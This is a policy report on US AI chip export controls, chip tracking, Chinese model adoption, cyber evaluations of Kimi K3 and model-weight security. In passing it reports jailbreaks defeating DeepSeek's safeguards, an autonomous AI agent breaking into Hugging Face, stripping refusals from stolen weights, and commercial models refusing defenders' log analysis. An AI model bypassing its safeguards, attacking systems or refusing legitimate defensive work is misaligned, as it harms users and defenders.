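| Workload monitoring | Whether a job is probably AI training | Works where the operator cooperates | Loss of confidentiality |
| Metering on the chip | How much computing a chip has done | Needs years of research | A foreign government could limit their use |

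The November rule relies directly on only one remedy, customer checks. BIS had already required them in January, when it made Chinese buyers of the H200 screen out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). Ansari (2026) rates 20 such mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and considers customer checks straightforward for a single cloud company. But a customer refused by one company can divide its work among several others, which do not share records.

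A location check uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

Maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres from it. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the key. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, which hides its location but gives investigators a reason to visit.

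The chip industry has given two answers about whether tracking chips is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who worked on the technical details, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already helps to locate chips, so it is hard to believe that the company couldn't provide location checks. Those checks might still fail against a determined attempt to fool them.

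Workload monitoring would help with the exemption for recommender systems. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work, which a data centre breaking the rules would have good reason to do.

Metering on the chip would be more powerful. In one design, thousands of small circuits across a chip each hold an allowance of computation that runs down with use, and the chip stops unless its owner obtains a new licence. The circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area. But no working prototype exists, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for such chips to become widespread. A cheaper approach would adapt the performance counters already in Nvidia's chips, but these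 were designed for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them.

Buyers' distrust may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. A chip that needs a foreign licence to keep running would confirm the suspicions that Chinese officials voiced about the H20. Location checks are much easier to defend because they can report where a chip is without revealing what it computes or letting anyone shut it down.

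### The two bills

The Chip Security Act would make some of these measures compulsory. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The House has put it and two other chip bills into the annual defence bill, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

The committee's version does not require location tracking, though it is known as a chip-tracking bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department may choose from several options, including location signals and periodic audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that audits at predictable times let a smuggler prepare. This is a good objection, given the alleged replica servers. Surprise visits would help, as would checking that a server's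 chips run, which a replica could not fake.

That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement on newly exported chips. If the final text keeps that deadline, the requirement might not start until December 2027, and it would not apply to the several hundred thousand chips that smugglers have probably already delivered.

The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed only the House, would give the November rule a stronger legal basis and let BIS cover data centres inside the United States. It is not among the three bills in the House's defence package, so it lacks their quicker route through the Senate. Until it passes, BIS's main leverage over a data centre that rents to Chinese companies is the threat of refusing it more chips.

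## Are other countries adopting Chinese AI, and would looser US controls stop them?

American export controls cannot stop a company in Brazil from downloading a Chinese model. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) argues that controls on American AI make such downloads more likely, because they redirect foreign demand to competitors rather than remove it. Chinese models have spread quickly since early 2025. How much of that spread looser American controls could have prevented depends on who uses the models and why.

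### How widely do people use Chinese AI?

BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* reports that by September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen models had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Chinese models had 17.1 percent of downloads and American ones 15.8 percent. China's lead was much larger in new fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further for a particular purpose. About 63 percent of those started from a Chinese model. The fine-tuning figure is probably a better measure of real interest, because fine-tuning takes effort, while an automated system can download the same file thousands of times. Neither figure measures how much people use the models, or in which countries.

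OpenRouter sells developers access to many companies' models and measures use in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Its customers used 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, 29 times as many as a year before, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and accounted for 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and accounted for 19 trillion. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine.

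These national totals seem to leave out every model below ninth place. CodeSOTA (2026) notes that OpenRouter's chart of vendors similarly groups all but the top nine as "Others". The Chinese share was therefore at least 53 percent, while the American share could have been from 9 to 47 percent. OpenRouter also misses most of the market, including developers' own services, the big cloud platforms, companies' private servers and consumer apps. Its customers can easily compare prices and switch models, which probably favours cheap ones.

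Token counts are a poor measure of revenue. Park (2026) lists a price of $0.14 per million input tokens for DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $5.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If those prices had applied to all the Chinese and American tokens in that November week, the American models would have earned about $96 million and the Chinese models about $16 million, even though the Chinese models handled nearly six times as many tokens. This example exaggerates the difference because it compares a small model with a flagship. But Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's income per token fell by about 60 percent as Chinese models took over half its traffic.

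Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek's share of consumer use was largest in China, Belarus, Cuba and Russia. Its share was small in North America and Europe, but Africans used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. These figures miss people who use a Chinese model without knowing it, such as customers talking to another company's chatbot that runs on one.

Some governments have built on Chinese models too. In November 2025 the national programme AI Singapore released a version of its Southeast Asian language model based on Qwen, after using models from Meta and Google for earlier versions. A government that adopts a Chinese model does not have to buy Chinese hardware, and Huawei has made much less progress selling its chips abroad than Chinese developers have made in spreading their models. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would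 run Huawei's AI servers on a national scale, but her office withdrew the remark the next day. Huawei cannot yet make enough AI chips for China, so it has few to export.

### Why do users choose Chinese models?

American companies are a useful comparison because they can buy any American model on the market without being restricted by export controls. Many use Chinese models anyway. Park, citing a CNBC investigation, reports that Chinese models had 4.5 percent of business tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025. Their share has been at least 30 percent every week since 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46 percent by the middle of the year. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, though the company says its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

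Price and openness are evidently enough for Chinese models to win customers, such as Airbnb, that have full access to American ones. Looser export rules would at best give a company in São Paulo the same access.

| Cause | Why it favours Chinese models | Could a looser US export rule change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Park puts them 60 to 90 percent below leading American models | Barely, since export rules do not set the price of a model |
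| Freedom to run and modify | Users can adapt the weights and keep data on their own servers | No, American developers choose to keep their best models closed |
| Language | Developers can train an open model further in their own language | No, unless Americans release better open models |
| Finance | Chinese cloud companies often undercut American ones | No, but loans and guarantees could |
| Distrust of Washington | Nobody can switch off a downloaded model | Partly, if buyers believe the looser rule will last |
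| Lack of access | Some users cannot get American chips or models | Yes, where Washington is willing to sell |

Of the reasons countries adopt Chinese AI, looser US controls would most directly affect lack of access to American technology. But the countries where lack of access matters most include Russia, Belarus and Cuba, which are under US arms embargoes, and hardly any advocates of freer exports want to sell frontier AI to them. Looser controls could do more in places such as Malaysia and Brazil, where local data centres now need licences for American chips. Even there, data centres that got chips sooner could use them to run Chinese models such as Qwen.

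Foreign customers looked for alternatives after the US restrictions of June 2026. Loosening the controls would not easily restore their trust, because the US government could tighten them again. An open-weight model gives these customers a fallback whatever the government does next.

Jamison's strongest point is that the flywheel effect also works for rivals, whose models improve with every customer they win. This is true of a chatbot or a paid service but much less true of a downloaded model, because the developer receives neither data nor payment from someone who runs a copy privately.

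Selling more chips to China could increase the use of Chinese AI abroad. Moonshot said in July that demand for Kimi K3 was pushing its chips to the limit, according to a headline cited in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). With more Nvidia chips, the company could serve more foreign customers.

### What are the security risks?

Whether a Chinese model exposes its users' data depends mostly on where it runs. A service hosted in China processes its users' messages there, but a company can run an open-weight model without sending anything to China. Airbnb says it uses only a few Chinese models, and only through approved American providers.

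Censorship is harder to avoid by moving the model to other servers. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) explains that developers must show China's internet regulator that a model meets strict content rules before offering it to the public. If they train the model to follow those rules, the effects remain in its weights wherever it runs. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI models, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. It also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

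The most important official test of a Chinese model so far concerns hacking. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 within a week of its release on 16 July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two main tests:

- **ExploitBench** gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack.
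- **The Last Ones** is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws turned into full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 or 7 of 10 attempts |

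Kimi K3 also beat GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for hacking a month earlier. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent and reached only step 11 of the network attack on average. The results cast doubt on Jamison's suggestion that a Chinese model released in June might match Anthropic's Mythos at cybersecurity.

Even one complete attack in ten attempts matters, because an attacker can try again. But the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack path that its designers had built in. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. They did not test it against a well-run company. They also ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench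 alone.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the network. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results do not compare what an ordinary customer could get each model to do. A criminal without special access may find a weaker model that cooperates more useful than a stronger one that refuses. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, so users can also modify whatever safeguards it has.

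Chinese models had been much less worrying only months earlier. In November 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics.

Cost matters as well as ability. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that, at advertised prices, an attempt to attack a simulated network using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which reports these figures, notes that they exclude the cost of computers, skilled staff and access to a target.

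### Does withholding an American model still delay attackers?

The usual reason for withholding a dangerous AI model is to slow attackers down while defenders prepare. Commey uses a mathematical model to examine when this works, comparing four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few safeguards. If a developer withholds its model, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can look for a substitute, and so can defenders, though often more slowly. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

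The table lists the main variables with Commey's baseline values. I, m and b measure harm and benefit in arbitrary units, and Δ is the change from releasing the model instead of controlling access.

| Variable | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| λS | Yearly rate at which sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute | 0.95 |
| λD | The same rate for defenders | 0.70 |
| qS and qD | How much capability the model gives attackers and defenders | 1.10 and 0.95 |
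| ρ | Discount rate, which gives later years less weight | 0.35 |
| Δb | Extra general benefit each year | 0.26 with safeguards, 0.32 without |
| Δm | Extra opportunistic misuse each year | 0.21 with safeguards, 0.60 without |
| ΔI | One-time cost of being unable to recall the weights | 0.38 with safeguards, 0.52 without |
| Δh | Harm that defenders prevent each year by using the model | Depends on the case |

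The average wait for a substitute is 1 ÷ λ, which gives about 1.05 years for the attackers and 1.43 for the defenders. After t years, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λt), so:

Expected capability that release adds = q × e^(−λt)

After one year, 39 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders would still be without a substitute. Release would therefore add 1.10 × 0.39, or 0.43, to the attackers' capability and 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.47, to the defenders'. In this case, defenders lose slightly more capability than attackers do if the model is withheld.

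The result reverses if the model is more than about 1.28 times as useful to attackers as to defenders, compared with 1.16 times in the baseline. It can also reverse if defenders find substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, where the model is equally useful to both sides, λS is 0.2 and λD is 1.5, release adds 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders. Opportunistic attackers usually gain most from release because they have almost no substitutes.

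Now suppose that a hostile state already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the model no longer affects what that state can do, and release is better than control if:

Δb + Δh − Δm > ρ × ΔI

With safeguards, the baseline values give 0.26 + Δh − 0.21 > 0.13, so release is better if defenders use the model to prevent more than about 0.08 units of harm a year. Without safeguards, they give 0.32 + Δh − 0.60 > 0.18, so defenders would have to prevent about 0.46 units, more than five times as much. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove safeguards, but safeguards still lower the threshold because they deter many opportunists.

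Commey chose these values to illustrate the argument, not to estimate the real world. When he ran the model with 2,048 combinations of values, open release with safeguards was best in 44 percent, early access for defenders in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and open release with few safeguards in 7 percent. The share for controlled access ranged from 8 to 32 percent depending on how widely he let the values vary. A government can therefore use the model to work out what to measure before it decides, but not to make the decision itself.

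Chinese models are adequate substitutes for the best American models on some tasks but not others. In July, Kimi K3 was no substitute for taking over a browser, so withholding the best American models could still have delayed an attacker who relied on open-weight ones. It was a partial substitute for attacking a weakly defended network. Chinese models were already good enough for some defensive work.

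In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack code, so they ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own servers instead. The incident shows that a Chinese model can help an American company defend itself, though a single case cannot establish how often American safeguards obstruct defenders.

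### Should governments restrict Chinese models, regulate them or compete?

By mid-November 2026 the US government had not restricted Chinese AI models, though officials had discussed many ways to do it. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to the Entity List in 2025. According to Just Security, officials have also suggested using emergency economic powers, banning Chinese models from government systems and having intelligence agencies send warning letters. The mildest proposal, which Reuters reported in November, would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Disclosure would shame some companies into switching, as the proposal's supporters intend, and would also provide much better data on adoption.

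Supporters of restrictions fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese AI. They also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on the output of a better one. American officials alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Moonshot denies this, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on it. Just Security argues that a company with evidence of theft should go to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports, rather than rely on national security powers.

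Restrictions make the most sense for government systems and critical infrastructure, where a hidden flaw would do the most harm and the government can enforce its own rules. A general ban would be much harder to justify, because attackers would ignore it while law-abiding defenders would lose a substitute. In Commey's terms, it would lower λD and leave λS almost unchanged. A US ban also would not stop anyone in Indonesia or Nigeria from using the same models.

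Most of the American industry opposes a ban. In a letter, 179 AI companies asked the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models but wants to stop companies based in authoritarian states from distilling American models. Both Anthropic and the companies that build products on cheap Chinese models have a commercial interest in their positions.

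Anthropic also supports safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Just Security would require these models, American or Chinese, to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before they could be sold in the United States. This is fairer than banning models by nationality and targets the actual danger. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that governments can test a Chinese model quickly, though it covered only hacking. Enforcement would be the weakness, because a regulator can order American cloud companies to stop offering a model but cannot retrieve copies that people have downloaded.

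Competing with Chinese models is the only one of these policies that gives users in other countries a new reason to choose American AI. An American open-weight model could match Chinese ones on price, freedom to modify and protection from sudden loss of access. The obstacle is that a developer that gives away its best model gives up much of the income that pays for the next one. Raschka estimates that the best American open-weight model is about twice as far behind the best closed models as the best Chinese open-weight model is.

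American developers might compete better with smaller models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital could afford. In 2025, OpenAI released open-weight models that run on a single chip, after testing what they could do if someone trained them for misuse. Better American open models would also help attackers, who can download them as easily as anyone else, and this risk grows as the models improve.

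### Will Beijing keep its best models open?

Chinese developers can share their models abroad only while their government allows it, and the government has begun to worry about that sharing. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Chinese officials talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The officials also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Jamison took the reports as a sign that China would hoard its best AI and lose influence abroad.

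The rules China proposed on 16 October are much looser than that. They would add 23 AI technologies to its list of restricted or banned exports, but would let companies keep serving foreigners through apps, websites and remote connections to a model, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would not cover models that developers have already made public. Companies have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, and the public consultation closed on 15 November.

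*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarises further details from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The controls would cover large models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, had more than 2 trillion weights or ranked among the world's ten most capable. They would also ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data". Open-source technology would get an automatic licence, so developers could report a release and go ahead at once. The account said DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission to release models openly and license them abroad.

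A successor to Kimi K3 with the same 2.8 trillion weights would fall under these rules. Moonshot could still publish it as long as the licence remained automatic. But Beijing would have advance notice of each major release and a legal basis for stopping it, and might do so if a Chinese model matched Mythos at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that relying on open-weight models is politically riskier than many people assume. If Beijing stopped new releases, foreign users could keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind each month.

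## Which safety conditions can be attached to an export?

A government can attach conditions to a sale instead of refusing it. It can limit how many chips a country receives, choose who runs the data centre, or require guards and audits. The most thorough American attempt to set such conditions was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, in its last days in office.

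### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) said that more capable models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, but that they could also bring large economic and social benefits if held securely. The bureau therefore tried to keep the biggest clusters of chips and the strongest models in a few trusted places while letting most ordinary trade continue.

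Companies from 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips at home almost freely. China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, along with Macau, stayed under a presumption of denial. Every other country, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, was in a middle group with limits on total processing performance (TPP).

Poland was in the middle group, and its limit of 790 million TPP would have allowed about 50,000 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. The table lists the main limits from the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) and converts them into H100s and the newer B300s.

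| Route for Polish buyers | Limit in TPP | H100s | B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's purchases in a year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 480 |
| Licensed sales to the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 14,000 |
| The same, if Poland gave Washington security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 28,000 |
| One approved Polish data-centre operator, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 90,000 |

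Poland could have used several of these routes at once, because BIS counted only licensed chips towards the national limit. American cloud companies offered another route, because a company approved by BIS could put up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country. A company with 2 million H100s worldwide could therefore have installed 140,000 in Poland. Each approved company had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and the 18 allies together.

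Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) treats these partnerships as a way to circumvent the cap. But the cap also pushed big orders towards approved operators, which had to accept much stricter security:

- Their data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest American standard for cloud services that hold unclassified government data, and an independent assessor had to confirm this every year.
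- Server rooms could have no windows, and each site needed a round-the-clock guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response.
- Nobody who had worked for the Chinese government or armed forces could have unescorted access.
- Operators had to stop depending on Chinese AI chips, plan against seizure of their own chips, and report their stock to BIS every six months.

The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could store these weights in most of the world if the site met the security standards, while companies from other countries faced a presumption of denial. The rule did not restrict the use of these models over the internet, so a Polish hospital could still have used one that way.

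Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. A Chinese developer could therefore have loosened the American control by releasing a more powerful open-weight model. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so the rule would have protected a new model's weights for a fairly short time.

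### Why did the Trump administration drop it?

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), it argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

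The strongest complaint was diplomatic. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of allies. Poland and Israel were not, and neither had an obvious way to join. The rule let governments negotiate a higher cap but did not describe how a country could leave the middle group. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) called the rule an attempt to create a two-tier world order and predicted it would probably backfire. The effect on innovation is harder to judge because most of the rule never applied.

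Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which appeared five days before the announcement, defended the rule's structure but found it too strict with friendly governments and too lenient with small buyers. It recommended adding the whole EU and Israel to the favoured group, raising India's cap and dropping the 7 percent limit. It also recommended cutting licence-free purchases from 1,700 H100s a year to about 300, because a buyer could set up several shell companies and use the full allowance through each.

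Carnegie argued for a worldwide system mainly on the grounds that controls on a few suspect countries push smugglers into other countries. BIS restricted sales to the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, partly over diversion to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. The licences that BIS began requiring for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries in November 2026 fit this pattern, although better intelligence about existing smuggling could also explain them.

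BIS promised a replacement rule in May 2025. For the next eighteen months it relied mostly on its older country lists, individual licences and agreements with particular governments. A Polish company can now buy American chips for its own use without a cap, while a Saudi company needs a licence.

### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and close ties to Washington, but they also do business with China. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and the rest to American companies. G42 is building the first large part of the campus, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle agreed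 to operate.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). That many GB300s have a TPP of nearly 2 billion, about two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's basic national cap. But the same rule would have allowed an approved Emirati operator 1.6 billion by the end of 2025 and 2.7 billion by mid-2026, so the approval departed less from Biden's policy on quantity than the national cap suggests. Humain wanted many more chips, and said on the day of the approval that it planned to buy 600,000 from Nvidia.

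On 10 July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, whose members can receive many controlled goods without individual licences (BIS, 2026). However, Baker McKenzie notes that exporters of AI chips still need a licence unless BIS has approved the recipient and every end user. The only Emirati commercial groups with this approval are G42 and Core42, and it expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI, also no longer need licences for AI chips.

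Much less is public about what the Emirates must do in return. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) mentions commitments to protect sensitive American technology. BIS's other reasons, listed in Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), concern the wider relationship, such as the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its trade with the United States. These reasons do not show that its data centres are well protected. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, say it is unclear what the United States gained.

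The Commerce Department said the November 2025 approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish those requirements. Naming the security standard each site must meet would let outsiders compare the agreements with the Diffusion Rule and would reveal little to an attacker, though there are good reasons to keep details such as a site's guard rota secret.

Deliveries are also hard to count, because governments and companies mostly announce approvals and plans. Microsoft, a partial exception, reported in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the Emirates and licences for another 60,400. If Microsoft compared the chips by TPP, those already in place equalled about 6,800 H100s. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a programme for about 27,000 chips in Saudi Arabia, starting in the last quarter of the year,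 with large-scale deployments planned from mid-2027. The programme covers less than a twentieth of the 600,000 chips Humain had talked of buying.

Qatar's agreement of November 2026 covers 300,000 chips. Up to 200,000 of them will go into data centres in Qatar that American companies own, according to Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). That leaves at least 100,000 for other owners or sites.

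### What could a thief do with stolen weights?

A developer that runs its own model can screen requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. A thief who stole the weights and had enough chips could run the model without these protections, and could retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer could not see how the copy was being used or switch it off. Storing the weights in an overseas data centre adds another place to steal them from, and puts the hardware within reach of local staff and the host government.

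The Diffusion Rule tried to slow such a theft by limiting how fast data could leave. Operators had to identify any connection through which someone could extract a model's weights within six months, and restrict it to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a model the size of Kimi K3, at one byte per weight, the threshold would be:

2.8 trillion bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 177,000 bytes a second

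An ordinary home internet connection is many times faster than that. A busy AI service also sends out text faster than that, so relying on a speed limit alone would make the model useless to customers. The operator has to make sure that the outgoing data contains the model's answers and not its weights.

In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that China's motives for stealing American AI had grown stronger. The best models now help with hacking, and Anthropic was not letting the public try its Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws. But Lohn described China's incentives as mixed, since its government blocks American AI services and discourages purchases of American chips.

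Most of Lohn's evidence on theft concerns smuggled chips, recruited researchers and distillation, none of which requires breaking into a data centre. Lohn cited no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Such a theft is plausible and would be very damaging, but there is little public evidence about how likely it is.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, proposes five levels of protection. Level 1 should stop an amateur, and Level 3 a criminal gang or a dishonest employee. Level 4 should stop a routine operation by a leading state, with 100 people, a year and $10 million. Level 5 should stop a state's highest-priority effort, with 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion. The report concludes that developers could not yet reach Level 5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

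FedRAMP High was designed for unclassified data, so meeting it would not show that a data centre could withstand a Level 5 attack. The Diffusion Rule's extra checks on staff and outgoing data would have helped, but probably not enough to stop one.

Strict conditions abroad also achieve little if the same model weights are easier to steal in California. Export conditions can currently require stricter security at a data centre in Abu Dhabi than federal law does at one in Texas. Lohn found few American laws that force developers to protect their systems, and those in California and New York are vague. He suggested that Congress require AI companies to prove they have good security before giving them public money or regulatory relief.

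### Conditions by country, customer or use

The Diffusion Rule combined three kinds of condition. Most later rules and agreements have relied more heavily on one or two of them.

| Basis | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | National caps; licences for Malaysia | An exporter knows where it is shipping | Honest buyers suffer, and smugglers can move |
| Customer | Approved status for G42 and Core42 | Good security earns better access | Officials must investigate each company |
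| Use | No training of the largest models for certain customers | It addresses the harmful activity directly | An outsider can rarely see what the chips are doing |

Country limits are the easiest to administer, but they measure risk crudely. A well-guarded data centre in Warsaw would have counted towards the same kind of cap as a poorly guarded one in a smuggling hub. Customer approval is fairer and gives companies a reason to improve, because they can lose their approved status, but it takes more work. Carnegie warned in 2025 that the Commerce and State departments lacked the staff to negotiate dozens of separate deals, and the Biden administration had needed months to help arrange just one, between Microsoft and G42.

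Approving exports customer by customer can also turn into political favour. If BIS publishes its requirements, a rejected company can see which ones it failed to meet, and a competitor can see whether G42 met the same standard. Without published requirements, outsiders cannot tell whether a company was approved on merit or because its government is well connected. The best arrangement would probably use country lists to decide how closely to examine each operator, then judge every operator's security by the same published test.

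### What can a government check after delivery?

Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with the operator's records, examine locks and interview guards. An independent assessor can test the computer systems. The Diffusion Rule also required operators from the middle group to list their customers and show they could confirm their chips had not left the country. All these checks need access to the site, so a government should secure that access before it ships the chips.

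BIS's threat to refuse further chips is strongest while a customer is still expanding and weakens once the customer has all the computing power it needs. A fixed expiry date, like the one for G42 and Core42, helps because BIS can renew the approval only if the company still qualifies, but the date stops helping if renewal becomes automatic.

Checking how chips are used is much harder than checking where they are. The Diffusion Rule barred approved operators from supporting censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive genetic collection, and required them to monitor their own compliance. But their regular reports to BIS covered chips and, for operators from the middle group, customers. An inspector can confirm that 10,000 chips are in the right building without learning whether a police force is using them to track dissidents. To find out, the operator would have to examine its customers'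 work, and many customers choose a data centre because it promises not to look.

Security conditions also suit both sides of a sale, because the American developer wants to protect its model and the buyer wants to protect its data. Limits on use are more likely to cause disagreement, particularly when the buyer is a government that considers surveillance an internal matter. They would also subject foreign buyers to restrictions that American companies do not face. BIS recognised this problem in the Diffusion Rule, which left operators free to run models for customers unless the United States placed equivalent restrictions on domestic data centres. The American AI Exports Program likewise includes questions about cybersecurity in its application but requires no model safeguards.

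To gain some control over how exported AI is used, a government can attach safety conditions to the model's operator. If OpenAI runs its own model in Abu Dhabi, it can refuse dangerous requests and suspend abusive customers there, much as it does in the United States. But a buyer that controls its own chips can install an open-weight model and choose which safeguards to keep.

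## What happened when the United States applied export controls to AI models?

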